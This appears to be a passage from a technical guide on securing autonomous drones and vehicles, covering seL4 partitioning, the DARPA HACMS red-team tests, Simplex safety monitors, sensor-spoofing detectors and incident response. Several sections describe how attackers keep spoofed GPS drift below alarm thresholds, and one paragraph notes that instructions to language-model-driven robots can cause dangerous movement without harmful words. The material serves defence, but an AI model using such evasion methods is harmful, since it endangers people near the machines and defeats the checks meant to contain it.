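A separate variant of seL4 can limit each program's share of processor time, so that a compromised camera program can't take the time the planner needs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) reports that the correctness proof of this variant is complete for RISC-V, but the proof for 64-bit Arm was still in progress in July. The release also fixed a bug that could crash the kernel during processor cache operations on 32-bit Arm.

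Developers have found other flaws in code that the proofs don't cover. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed one that had been present since version 4.0.0 and could crash the kernel on x86 computers with virtual machines. Version 17.0.0 followed an audit of unverified code, and Anthropic reported several of the problems fixed in that release. An owner who relies on seL4 therefore still needs to install updates and choose the processor carefully.

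### The four-step retrofit of Boeing's Little Bird

Few companies can afford to rewrite all their software. During DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, Boeing engineers showed how to add seL4 to an existing machine, the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. Its flight computer controls the flying, and its mission computer communicates with the ground station and handles the camera. The mission computer originally ran a single large application of 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux.

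Klein and colleagues give a simplified account of the retrofit in four steps:

1. **One virtual machine.** The engineers put the whole Linux system, unchanged, in a virtual machine on seL4. This brought no security benefit, because an intruder could still reach everything inside the virtual machine, but it made the next step possible.
2. **Several virtual machines.** They put ground-station communication in one virtual machine, and the camera and Wi-Fi in another. A separate program gave both access to the network. The engineers allowed only the messages that each part needed.
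3. **Native components.** They replaced the ground-station virtual machine with three smaller programs that run directly on seL4, for communication, encryption and mission management. They wrote these in Ivory, a language that prevents memory-safety bugs. The camera and Wi-Fi stayed on Linux because rewriting them would have taken more effort than it was worth.
4. **Overall assurance.** They considered what an intruder could do from each part. The network program was ordinary C code, but an intruder there could only block or alter encrypted messages, and couldn't forge a valid command. An intruder in the camera's virtual machine could send false data to the mission manager, which therefore had to check what it received.

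Dividing the software into more partitions confines an intruder more tightly, but the programs spend more time exchanging messages and the engineers have more code to reorganise.

The flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without seL4's proofs. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues explain in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the designers accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. An attacker with access to the flight computer's wiring could bypass seL4.

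### The same steps on the example drone

The drone's engineer first disconnects the camera from the shared network and connects it only to the mission computer. The mission computer gets a 64-bit Arm processor, because seL4's proofs for it cover virtual machines. After the four steps, its software looks like this:

| Partition | What it may do | What an intruder there could still do |
|---|---|---|
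| Radio driver | Pass encrypted messages to and from the authentication program | Block or delay messages |
| Authentication program | Hold the keys and pass valid commands to the planner | Forge commands to the planner |
| Mission planner | Send points and speeds to the flight computer | Send the drone to the wrong place |
| Camera virtual machine, with Linux | Store pictures and report crack positions to the planner | Steal or alter pictures; report false cracks |
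| Wi-Fi virtual machine, with Linux | Read flight records and pass update files to the update checker | Copy flight records; block updates |
| Update checker | Save signed files for the boot chain to check again | Block updates; save a file that the boot chain should reject |

The drone's engineer puts the Wi-Fi and camera in separate virtual machines, which Boeing's engineers did not do. This takes more memory, but it prevents someone who breaks in through the Wi-Fi from stealing pictures of a power station. The flight computer also gets a filter that accepts only points and speeds from the mission computer, so the filter blocks any command to stop the motors, even if the planner is compromised.

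Suppose the new design costs $300,000 and cuts an intruder's chance of reaching the flight computer from 10% to 2%. The yearly chance of an accident then falls from 1% to 0.2% (0.2 × 0.02 × 0.5). If an accident costs $4 million, the design saves $32,000 a year on average, and the owner would need more than nine years to recover the $300,000.

The savings on safety tests could be much larger. If eight of the twelve monthly fixes affect only the Linux virtual machines, and the assessors agree that these can't disturb the flight, the owner can skip eight rounds of flight tests at $30,000 each, saving another $240,000 a year. The design would then pay for itself in just over a year. These figures are invented, but for an owner who has to install many fixes, the savings on tests may be the better reason to divide the software.

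Partitions don't stop a false navigation signal, nor a dangerous job sent with a stolen password. The drone would treat both as genuine.

### Attacks on the Little Bird and the quadcopter

DARPA hired a red team to attack the HACMS vehicles before and after the changes. Draper Laboratory led the team, which included penetration testers from Assured Information Security and researchers from Oxford University.

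In 2013, the team attacked the unmodified Little Bird and gained enough control to crash it or send it anywhere. Cofer and colleagues say this took less than an hour, because of configuration and memory problems involving other companies' components. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers had been confident the helicopter was immune. The team also broke into an ordinary hobby quadcopter in several ways, including by hijacking its unencrypted radio link.

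The researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code and divided up its mission computer. The red team then failed to take over the quadcopter. After the same approach was applied to the Little Bird helicopter, the red team had six weeks to attack it. The team had the design documents, source code and compiled programs, which few real attackers would have, but still couldn't get in.

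DARPA then ran an assumed-breach test, giving the team root access (full administrator control) to the Linux system in the camera partition. The team couldn't reach or disrupt other parts of the helicopter.

In February 2017, the researchers repeated the test in flight near Mesa, Arizona. In one attack, a compromised maintenance device in a USB socket released a virus designed to spread from the data-logging software and disable the camera. In another, malicious camera software was designed to change the route and send the helicopter into simulated restricted airspace. Both failed. DARPA describes two test pilots at the controls, while Klein and colleagues say the safety pilot never touched them. The flight showed that the defences worked without making the helicopter harder to fly. But the attacks had planned starting points and goals, so the six-week search on the ground is better evidence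 about unknown flaws.

DARPA took the quadcopter to the DEF CON hacker conference on 6 August 2021 and invited people to attack it. Gernot Heiser (2021) announced on a seL4 mailing list that nobody had succeeded, but he didn't say how many people had tried or for how long. A skilled attacker may also have had little reason to reveal a valuable flaw at a public event.

### What the red team could still do

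DARPA writes of the protected helicopter, "To this day, the system has yet to be successfully hacked." The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), describes an "unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack" but also reports that vulnerabilities remained in the HACMS vehicles at the end of the programme.

Some problems came from specifications that didn't match what people wanted. The red team got an aircraft to violate its geofence, the boundary of the area where it may fly. It also found a way to make a ground vehicle hit obstacles, because the designers had used a poor model of the vehicle's braking. Suppose the model assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared when the vehicle can manage only 4. At 10 metres per second, the software will allow 8.3 metres for a stop that takes 12.5, so the vehicle can hit an obstacle even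 if the software has been proven to follow the model.

The radio links also had weaknesses, partly because DARPA had excluded many aspects of communications security from the programme early on. Cofer and colleagues likewise excluded jamming, and assumed that every command from an authorised user was legitimate. Someone who stole an operator's identity could therefore still have given the aircraft orders.

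Other weaknesses came from people who misunderstood the tools. Draper Laboratory warns that non-experts may build an insecure system because they think a tool provides a guarantee that it doesn't.

The red team's findings are compatible with DARPA's claim if "hacked" means breaking out of a partition. Cofer and colleagues quote the team as finding no isolation failures or memory corruption in the formally verified components it assessed in the last phase. But if an attacker steered a vehicle into an obstacle, its owner would reasonably call it hacked. DARPA's claim is too broad for the programme as a whole, though the tests are good evidence for the narrower claim about isolation.

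DARPA also writes that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera partition. That guarantee depends on the assumptions behind the proofs. The Little Bird's original mission computer had an x86 processor, for which seL4 still has no verified version that supports virtual machines. If the retrofitted helicopter used the same kind of processor, the evidence for its isolation came from careful design and six weeks of testing, not a complete proof.

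### From HACMS to PROVERS

DARPA has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. The carmaker NIO has used seL4 in production cars since the ONVO L60 of 2024, according to Heiser. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* offers a retrofit that combines seL4 with run-time monitors for older drones that use MAVLink. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* describes further projects for satellites, military ground vehicles and a small robot that soldiers and police can throw into a building.

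DARPA's PROVERS programme addresses the shortage of specialists suggested by Draper Laboratory's findings. It aims to build verification tools that ordinary defence and aerospace engineers can use in their normal work, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4. Part of the work is to extend the seL4 proofs to more hardware. Klein reports in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025) that the share of Arm platforms with a verified seL4 rose from 13% to 90% in a year.

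*Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, September 2025) reports a test with Collins Aerospace software that lets several drones plan and fly a surveillance mission together. The engineers ran the software unchanged in a virtual machine on seL4, using a real circuit board connected to simulated aircraft. The simulated drones flew as they had in an earlier flight demonstration.

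The software needed several processor cores, but seL4's support for them was unfinished, so the engineers ran one part on seL4 and simulated two others elsewhere. The test showed that the software worked on seL4, but it didn't include an attack. It also went little further than the first step of the Little Bird retrofit, because Linux and the mission software still shared one virtual machine. Cofer points out that this virtual machine had only one connection to the outside, which gives an attacker fewer ways in. The planned next steps include firewalls, a program that watches for unusual behaviour, and support for several cores.

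A small drone maker would still find seL4 hard to use, because it comes without a file system, network software or device drivers. Heiser says most successful projects so far have either worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several graduates from their university. He expects this to change as companies adopt ready-made systems built on seL4, such as the commercial Kry10 OS and the free LionsOS. A second-year student wrote a LionsOS driver for one network chip in 569 lines of code, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. Heiser expects LionsOS's own proofs to be finished in 2027.

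## Keeping movement safe when a computer or sensor is compromised

The new partitions stop an intruder in the example drone's camera from reaching the motors. But an intruder in the mission planner can still send the drone to the wrong place, and a false navigation signal can do so without any break-in. Designers can therefore add a layer that checks what each command would make the machine do, regardless of where the command came from.

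### The Simplex architecture

Engineers often build this layer with the Simplex architecture, which has three parts. A capable controller does the normal work but is too complex to trust, perhaps because it contains a neural network. A simple controller can do very little, but engineers can test and verify it thoroughly. A monitor decides which controller operates the machine.

The example drone's engineer adds a small safety computer between the flight computer and the motors. The mission computer and flight computer together count as the capable controller. The safety computer runs the monitor and a simple controller that can only brake, hover and land.

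The monitor uses two sets of states, where a state is the drone's position, speed and tilt at one moment. *Certified Control* (2021) describes the safe region as the states that meet the safety limits, such as staying inside the geofence. The recovery region is the smaller set of states within it from which the simple controller can always keep the drone safe. A drone 5 metres inside the geofence and flying towards the boundary at 12 metres per second is still in the safe region, but it has already left the recovery region because it can't stop before crossing the boundary.

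Many times a second, the safety computer does the following:

1. It receives the capable controller's motor commands, while the simple controller calculates its own.
2. The monitor predicts the drone's state a moment later if the motors obey the capable controller.
3. If that state is in the recovery region, the monitor passes on the capable controller's commands.
4. If not, the monitor sends the simple controller's commands instead.
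5. The simple controller keeps control until the drone is well inside the recovery region again. An owner who suspects an attack could have it land the drone instead.

The monitor doesn't need to determine whether an intruder, a bug or a bad plan produced the dangerous command. Other designs switch controllers only after detecting a problem. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested one such design on a small model car. The car switches to a trusted backup module when it detects a blinded depth camera or altered software, so an attack it doesn't detect won't trigger the switch.

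Checks on movement are also useful for robots that take instructions through a language model. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms* that an instruction can lead to a dangerous movement even if it contains no harmful words. They recommend run-time checks and hardware safeguards as well as text filters.

### When the drone has to brake

Suppose the drone is flying straight at the geofence at 12 metres per second, and the simple controller can slow it by 4 metres per second every second. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the motors take another 0.2 seconds to respond, so up to 0.3 seconds pass before braking starts. The drone's measured position may be wrong by 2 metres.

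At a steady speed, the drone would cover 3.6 metres in those 0.3 seconds. Its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 144 ÷ 8 = 18 metres. With the 2-metre position error included, the monitor would have to take control 23.6 metres from the geofence.

An intruder wouldn't keep the drone's speed steady, though. If the drone accelerates as hard as it can brake, it reaches 13.2 metres per second and travels 3.8 metres before braking starts. It then needs 21.8 metres to stop, so the monitor has to take over at 27.6 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general method of shrinking the recovery region by a margin based on how fast the state can change and the length of each time step.

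| Speed towards the geofence | Distance before braking starts | Braking distance | Position error | Monitor takes over at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 2.0 m | 6.5 m | 2 m | 10.5 m |
| 12 m/s | 3.8 m | 21.8 m | 2 m | 27.6 m |
| 18 m/s | 5.6 m | 46.1 m | 2 m | 53.7 m |

This margin slows the drone's work. To photograph part of a bridge 5 metres from the geofence, the drone has to approach at no more than about 2.7 metres per second.

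The margin can be too small if the figures used to calculate it are wrong. If a tailwind cuts the drone's braking from 4 to 3 metres per second squared, a drone that starts at 12 metres per second could overshoot the geofence by about 7 metres. The geofence that the HACMS red team got past also failed because of its specification.

### Making the monitor and simple controller trustworthy

A backup controller can be very simple. In Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, it performs a single preset manoeuvre, rolling and pulling up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses this example and describes a disagreement among engineers. Some want to verify the backup controller and the switching rule thoroughly, so that they can certify a machine whose main controller nobody can verify. Others want a design that stays safe without any assumptions about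 the backup controller.

In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show how to do without those assumptions. Their monitor checks each proposed sequence of commands during operation and keeps the last one that passed. If a new sequence fails, the machine follows the stored one. They prove that this is safe and apply it to groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks, which avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The drawback is that the safety computer must do more work during flight, when it has little time.

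Calculating the recovery region, the set of states from which the backup controller can recover, is still difficult. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes methods that calculate a simple rule in advance and others that predict the machine's possible movements during operation. Either way, the switching rule depends on how well engineers have described that region. The braking calculation above may be enough for a drone that can stop and hover, but a fast aircraft that can't hover needs much more analysis.

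The guarantee also fails if the monitor stops running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that the monitor and simple controller have to run in every control cycle, so an operating-system crash that stops either one can make the machine unsafe. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts both on a separate chip, and the example drone's safety computer has its own processor for the same reason. The monitor in *S3A* watches the computer's own behaviour as well as the machine's movement.

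Simplex enforces only the limits its designers wrote down, so an intruder could still make the drone skip half an inspection or hit a bridge inside the geofence. The engineer can add a minimum distance from obstacles, but the safety computer then needs a sensor to detect them.

### Giving the monitor its own measurements

Suppose the drone is 20 metres from the geofence, but a false navigation signal makes it appear to be 50 metres away. The monitor calculates that the drone needs 27.6 metres, so it does not intervene. Bulusu notes that a check on software can't prevent this, because the software is working correctly with a false position. The Simplex drone in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) is protected from a faulty controller, but both of its controllers receive the same sensor data, so a false reading would cause errors in both.

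The safety computer needs sensors that work on a different principle, or at least fail under different conditions, because a second satellite receiver of the same make would pick up the same false signal. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) review attacks that use sound, light or electrical interference in *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*. They note that different motion sensors usually resonate at different frequencies, so it would be hard to disturb them all with one sound. However, interference that travels along the wiring can reach every spare sensor at once.

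Most machines combine their sensor readings into one estimate and give more weight to the readings that seem most precise. An attacker can exploit this weighting. Xiao and colleagues describe an attack on a driverless car that combines satellite navigation, motion sensors and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. When the motion sensors and lidar became uncertain, the car relied mainly on the satellite position, so a false satellite signal could control the estimate. The safety computer should therefore compare readings before combining them.

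The engineer gives the safety computer its own motion sensor, a barometer to measure height, and a small camera that measures movement over the ground. At an invented $45 a drone, this costs $45,000 for the fleet. These sensors can reveal a sudden jump in the satellite position, but they can't replace satellite positioning for a whole flight, because the camera and motion sensor measure changes in position and their small errors add up.

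### Checking readings against each other and against physics

A consistency check predicts what a sensor should report and compares the prediction with the actual reading. The prediction can come from another sensor: the barometer and satellite receiver, for example, should roughly agree on height. It can also come from a physical model, which uses the drone's weight, shape and motor commands to calculate how it should move.

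At 12 metres per second, the drone should move 1.2 metres in a tenth of a second. If the receiver reports a movement of 2.9 metres, the difference, called the residual, is 1.7 metres. Wind and measurement noise produce small residuals all the time, so an alarm after every residual would be useless. One solution is to keep a running total called CUSUM:

new total = old total + size of the residual − allowance for normal error

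The total can't fall below zero, and the alarm goes off when the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the allowance is 0.2 metres and the threshold is 3 metres. Normal residuals of 0.1 metres keep the total at zero. If every reading adds 1.7 metres of false movement, the total rises to 1.5, 3.0 and then 4.5, and the alarm goes off after 0.3 seconds.

### Early tests on drones and small vehicles

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, built an early detector of this type. They flew or drove each vehicle through 20 test missions and used the records to fit equations that predict its next state from its current state and target. They then added a small checking program to the vehicle's main control loop. The program summed the squared prediction errors over a window of 0.5 to 4.7 seconds, depending on the vehicle, and raised an alarm if the average was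 too high. It reset the total at the end of each window.

The researchers tested 11 combinations of vehicle and control software, using four real vehicles and several simulated ones. The detector caught every attack, on average within 0.2 seconds, and raised no false alarms in 20 normal missions per combination. It slowed the control software by less than 2.3%. The researchers had no equipment to carry out attacks with sound or radio, so they imitated the effects by changing the readings in software.

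A fleet owner would need more evidence about false alarms. If the detector gave a false alarm in 1% of missions, there would be an 11% chance of seeing none in those 220 missions. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 drones each flying once a day would make about ten unnecessary landings a day. Choi and colleagues also assumed that the attacker doesn't know the vehicle's internal workings. The example drone's owner can't assume this, because the owner is planning for an attacker who can buy a drone and take it apart.

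*SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) tested attackers who do know how the detector works. It described the drone's movement with 12 equations that fit the real physics better than the straight-line approximations in the earlier work. It also replaced the window with a running total (CUSUM), so an attacker can't exploit regular resets. SAVIOR detected a false satellite position after 0.2 seconds and a false camera picture on a small car after 0.1 seconds. It used about 5% of the drone's processor time.

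When Quinonez and colleagues set both detectors to catch nearly all attacks, SAVIOR's false-alarm rate was below 2%, while that of Choi and colleagues' earlier method was around 40%. The size of this gap may depend on the settings, because Quinonez and colleagues set up the earlier method themselves, with a three-second window, whereas Choi and colleagues had reported no false alarms after choosing the settings for each vehicle.

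Both detectors can mistake wind for an attack. Choi and colleagues found only small errors at wind speeds below 25 metres per second, but a sudden gust set off false alarms in SAVIOR's simulations. Adding a wind sensor prevented them. SAVIOR also needs at least one uncompromised sensor or motor signal that reveals the inconsistency. An intruder who controls the software it runs in could switch it off, so it would be better protected on the drone's separate safety computer.

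### Attacks that stay below the alarm threshold

In the CUSUM example, an attacker can add exactly 0.2 metres of false movement to every reading. The allowance cancels it each time, so the total stays at zero. After 30 seconds, ignoring noise, the reported position is wrong by 60 metres and no alarm has gone off.

Lowering the allowance reduces this error but causes more false alarms. Quinonez and colleagues therefore judged detectors by how much harm an undetected attacker could do. In one test, they falsified the drone's height readings for 20 seconds while staying just below the alarm threshold. The drone crashed with the earlier method, but with SAVIOR it lost some height and recovered when the attack ended.

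In *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques* (2020), Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman also caused crashes and large deviations without setting off the detectors they tested. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) describes the same weakness in general terms: detectors respond well to sudden jumps but raise no alarm during slow drift until the error is large.

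A mathematical result suggests that better tuning can't fully solve the problem. According to *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024), an attacker who controls only a drone's satellite position readings can push some drones arbitrarily far off course without detection. The result applies to drones whose control system is "incrementally stable", which roughly means that two flights with the same instructions but slightly different starting points grow more alike over time. This property is normally desirable, but it helps the attacker because a drone that is gradually drifting off course behaves much like one on a normal flight.

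Drones that fly together can't detect GNSS spoofing by comparing their positions if the attacker shifts all the reported positions by the same amount, because the distances between them still look correct. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, simulated this attack and found that a detector based on those distances flagged it only 1.7% of the time, below its expected false-alarm rate. The standard check in the ArduPilot flight software also raised no alarm. A monitor designed to detect slow drift caught all 20 attacks at each speed tested, from 2 to 20 centimetres per second, but it gave a false alarm in one of ten normal runs.

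After an alarm alerts the drones that their position is wrong, they still need a way to work out where they are. In simulation, Park and Yoo gave some of the drones an independent position reference, such as a camera that recognises landmarks or a radio beacon at a known place. The group then recovered its positions to a median error of 0.39 metres when the satellite positions were wrong by about 10 metres. The method fails if most of the references are compromised.

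The independent reference can drift too, and an attacker can hide behind its drift. In one set of simulations, Park and Yoo found this limit:

slowest attack the group can detect ≈ 2.66 × the reference's drift + 1.3 centimetres per second

If the reference drifts by 1 centimetre per second, an attack slower than about 4 centimetres per second would escape detection. If the same limit applied to the example drone, a steady attack could move it nearly 12 metres in five minutes. An attacker who starts slowly and speeds up later could avoid the alarm for longer.

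The engineer can use this result in the geofence calculation by raising the allowance for position error from 2 metres to 12. The monitor then takes over 37.6 metres from the geofence instead of 27.6, so an undetected attack is less likely to take the drone over it. The engineer can also require the drone to recognise a surveyed landmark every five minutes, and to land if it can't.

Another approach is to expose false sensor readings by deliberately changing how the vehicle moves. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, 2026) simulates a drone that calculates which readings are possible if no sensor is compromised and which are possible under each suspected attack. The drone then makes small changes to its movement that separate these sets until the actual readings can fit only one. This works when several sensors give false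 readings at once, but the drone still needs some secure sensors and flies less smoothly during the test.

### Choosing a safe state

Once a check fails, the machine has to respond. *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Kate and colleagues, 2020) describes software that kept vehicles, including a real quadcopter and a ground rover, under control during attacks on several sensors. Such recovery may give a machine enough time to reach its safe state, even if it shouldn't continue its job.

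The designer should choose a safe state that the machine can reach with whatever still works after the attack. One safe state is rarely enough, because the best one may need the sensor that has failed.

| Machine | Preferred safe state | What it needs to get there | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Parked at the roadside | Steering, brakes and a view of the lane | Slow to a stop in its lane with warning lights on |
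| Inspection drone | Landed on ground that the owner has surveyed | Motors, motion sensors and a trusted position | Descend where it is, using the downward camera to avoid drifting |
| Walking robot | Sitting or kneeling, with its joints locked | Joint motors, a sense of balance and level ground | Lower its body quickly, away from people |

The car is hard to keep safe while it is getting to the roadside. If its cameras are unreliable, changing lanes may be more dangerous than stopping where it is. In a tunnel or on a level crossing, the car may have to keep moving slowly before it can stop.

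Many drones return to their starting point when something goes wrong, which is a poor choice if the satellite position is false. A drone without a trusted position can still stay level and descend, but it drifts with the wind. From 45 metres, a descent at 1.5 metres per second takes 30 seconds, and a wind of 5 metres per second could carry the drone up to 150 metres sideways. Descending twice as fast halves the drift, but the drone lands harder. The drone can use its downward camera to cancel much of the drift if the camera can see the ground clearly.

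Factory robots often have a red button that cuts the power. An arm bolted to the floor can stop safely this way if its brakes hold it, but a walking robot needs power to stay upright. Cutting the power may make it fall on the person who pressed the button. The robot has to lower itself before the power goes off, and on a staircase it may have to climb to the next landing before it can kneel.

Designers should test all of these fallbacks. Feng and colleagues suggest deliberately causing faults, then measuring how often the machine recovers, how long recovery takes, and how quickly its hardware safeguards respond.

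### How attackers can misuse the safe state

Any outside signal that triggers the safe state also gives strangers a way to stop the machine. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by putting a traffic cone on the bonnet. The cars stopped as a precaution, but this blocked the road.

The example drone's owner faces a similar problem. In the attack tree, most of the $80,000 for the false navigation signal pays for a skilled operator who can steer the drone. An attacker who only wants to force it down may not need that skill, because even a clumsy false signal will set off the alarm. A thief could wait underneath to collect the drone and its pictures. A competitor could force drones down every day until the owner's customers lost patience.

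Turning off the safe state would be worse, but the drone can respond in stages. If one sensor disagrees with several independent ones, the drone stops using it and slows down. If the safety computer can't tell which reading is wrong, the drone brakes and hovers for up to 20 seconds while it looks for a landmark. It lands only if the problem remains, preferably at a surveyed spot that strangers can't easily reach. If the drone is about to cross the geofence or hit something, the monitor still takes over at once.

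If the attack is real, this twenty-second delay gives the attacker more time, and hovering uses battery power. The owner should set the length of the delay by comparing the likely harm from a false alarm with the likely harm from a late response. Over a busy road, where even a controlled landing could cause a crash, the drone should first move to the side if it still can.

The owner also has to protect commands that stop many machines together. An emergency command that grounds all 1,000 drones is useful when someone discovers a serious flaw, but an intruder who can send it can close the business for a day. The command therefore needs a signature and a second person's approval, like any other fleet-wide change. It should also let each drone choose its own place to land, because drones that stopped their motors in the air would fall.

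### The Triton attack of 2017

In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Such a plant has ordinary controllers to run the process and separate safety controllers to shut it down if, for example, the pressure in a tank rises too high. The safety controllers do much the same job as the monitor in Simplex. An intruder who disables them and also controls the ordinary equipment could cause an explosion or release poisonous gas.

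The plant used Triconex safety controllers made by Schneider Electric. The intruders took over an engineering workstation that could reprogram the controllers and used it to install malware now known as Triton. The controllers have a physical key switch that should block new programs during normal operation, but someone had left it in the position that allows them.

The security company FireEye investigated and concluded that the intruders probably wanted to be able to cause physical damage. They could have shut the plant down immediately, but they kept trying to get working code into the controllers. Before they succeeded, a comparison between redundant processors failed, and the controllers shut the plant down. A US indictment made public in 2022 describes two such emergency shutdowns.

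The plant was fortunate that an error in the attackers' work caused the shutdowns. Redundant processors may all accept the same malicious program if it contains no errors, and the safety controllers could then have appeared normal until the plant needed them.

Triton shows that a safety layer needs at least as much protection as the machine it supervises. The example drone's safety computer therefore has no radio or Wi-Fi. It accepts only fixed-format motor commands from the flight computer, and it reports its condition over a one-way link. To change its software, a technician has to connect a cable and turn a switch under a screwed-down cover, and the new software still needs a valid signature.

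People will sometimes leave the switch in the programming position, as they did at the plant, so the drone will not take off while the switch is there. Before each flight, the safety computer simulates a geofence breach with the motors off to confirm that it would take control. Malicious software could fake this result, so technicians occasionally connect test equipment to the motor wires and check the commands directly.

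These precautions make updates slow, because a technician has to visit every drone. A program that can only brake, hover and land should rarely need changing, which is another reason to keep it small.

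## Detecting an intrusion, recovering, and protecting the rest of the fleet

The example drone's safety computer can stop a compromised mission computer from flying the drone past the geofence, but it doesn't remove the intruder. The intruder can keep stealing pictures, wait for a better opportunity, or try to reach the other 999 drones. So the owner has to notice the break-in, clean the drone, and check the rest of the fleet.

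### From the alarm back to normal service

Suppose a detector finds during a flight that someone has altered a program on the mission computer. The response could go like this:

1. The detector raises an alarm, and the drone saves its recent records where the mission computer can't change them.
2. The drone restricts the intruder by switching off the Wi-Fi. The fleet server now accepts only position reports from that drone.
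3. The drone abandons the inspection, but the flight computer and safety computer keep it in the air and bring it to a surveyed landing place.
4. A technician copies the mission computer's memory and storage, then reloads its software from a trusted copy.
5. The technician replaces every key the mission computer held. This comes after the reload because an intruder who was still there could read the new keys.
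6. An engineer studies the copies to find out how the intruder got in, closes that route and looks for the same signs on other drones.
7. The drone makes a test flight over an empty field. If its records look normal, it goes back to work.

People under pressure to resume inspections may reload the software without copying anything first. Reloading destroys much of the evidence the engineer needs, and the drone returns to service with the same flaw.

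### What detectors look for

Unusual message timing is one of the simplest signs of an intruder. Many controllers on a vehicle's network send messages at fixed intervals. If the brake controller reports the car's speed every 10 milliseconds, a detector should count 100 reports a second, and an intruder who adds false ones will raise the count. The method needs little computing power, but it misses an intruder who has taken over the brake controller and sends false speeds on time. It also works poorly for irregular messages, such as those from a door switch.

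A basic CAN message doesn't show who sent it, so some detectors try to recognise the sender's hardware. Some do this by timing messages, because every controller has a clock that runs slightly fast or slow. If the brake controller's clock is fast by 100 parts in a million, its messages will be a millisecond early after ten seconds, while a radio unit's would drift by a different amount. Sagong and colleagues showed in *Cloaking the Clock* (2018) that an attacker can copy this drift by adjusting when each message leaves. Other detectors measure small differences in the voltage each controller puts on the wire. Software can't easily copy these differences, but they change with temperature, so the detector has to keep relearning them.

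A computer can detect altered files by hashing them and comparing the result with a stored value. Tsai and colleagues tested this on their model car, whose main computer regularly checked the files of its object-recognition program. They altered the files five times under each set of conditions, at speeds from 0.5 to 1.75 metres per second and with checks every one, three or five seconds. The car detected every change, and in one recorded run it did so within 0.030 seconds and restored the trusted files in another 0.002 seconds.

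Detection can take much longer than in that run, because a change made just after one check goes unnoticed until the next. With checks every five seconds, the example drone could fly 60 metres before the next check. Tsai and colleagues say that constantly hashing all the software in a full-size vehicle may be impractical, and suggest checking only the files that affect safety. File hashing also misses malicious code that exists only in working memory.

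Detectors can also look for unusual behaviour, for example by comparing a drone's movement with a physical model. Tsai and colleagues blinded their car's depth camera with a laser and trained seven machine-learning methods to recognise the effects. The most accurate method caught 89% of the attack samples, and 80% of its alarms were genuine. After adjusting its alarm threshold, they reported no missed attacks and false alarms on 3.98% of normal samples. They appear to have chosen the threshold using the same samples they tested it on, so the earlier figures are a safer guide.

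### Why rare false alarms add up

A false-alarm rate of 3.98% would produce about 143 false alarms an hour from a detector that checked once a second. Detectors that examine every message need a far lower rate. Suppose a vehicle's network carries 2,000 messages a second and the detector gives one false alarm per million messages:

2,000 × 3,600 = 7.2 million messages an hour

7.2 million ÷ 1 million = 7.2 false alarms an hour

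If each of the 1,000 drones had such a network and flew for an hour a day, the owner would get 7,200 false alarms a day. Checking them at one minute each would take 15 people eight hours. To limit the fleet to one false alarm a day, the owner would need a detector that wrongly flagged only one in 7.2 billion messages.

The engineer could require two suspicious messages in a row before raising an alarm. If the mistakes were independent, the fleet would then have a false alarm about once every 139 days. But a loose connector can delay many messages in a row, so the real improvement would be smaller.

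Even if a detector makes few errors, most of its alarms can be false, because real attacks are rare. Suppose an intruder attacks one flight in 10,000, and the detector catches 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1% of normal flights. Over 10,000 flights, it will almost certainly catch the attack, but it will also give about 100 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms are genuine. The same problem applies to the 80% figure for the model car, because about half of the samples in that data were attacks.

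### Responding automatically

A drone in flight can't wait for someone to investigate, so it has to act on alarms that are probably false. Whether an action is worthwhile depends on its drawbacks and how much harm it would prevent. The figures in this table are invented.

| Response | Cost each time | Harm prevented if the alarm is genuine | Worth doing if the chance of a genuine alarm is above |
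|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the Wi-Fi until landing | $5 | $10,000 | 0.05% |
| Abandon the job and fly home | $150 | $30,000 | 0.5% |
| Land immediately beside a busy road | $2,000 | $40,000 | 5% |

When only 1% of alarms are genuine, the drone should switch off the Wi-Fi and fly home rather than land beside the road, which would cost $2,000 to prevent an expected $400 of damage.

If a second detector is as accurate as the first but makes its mistakes independently, both will flag the attacked flight and about one normal flight in 10,000. An alarm from both is then about 50% likely to be genuine, which easily justifies landing.

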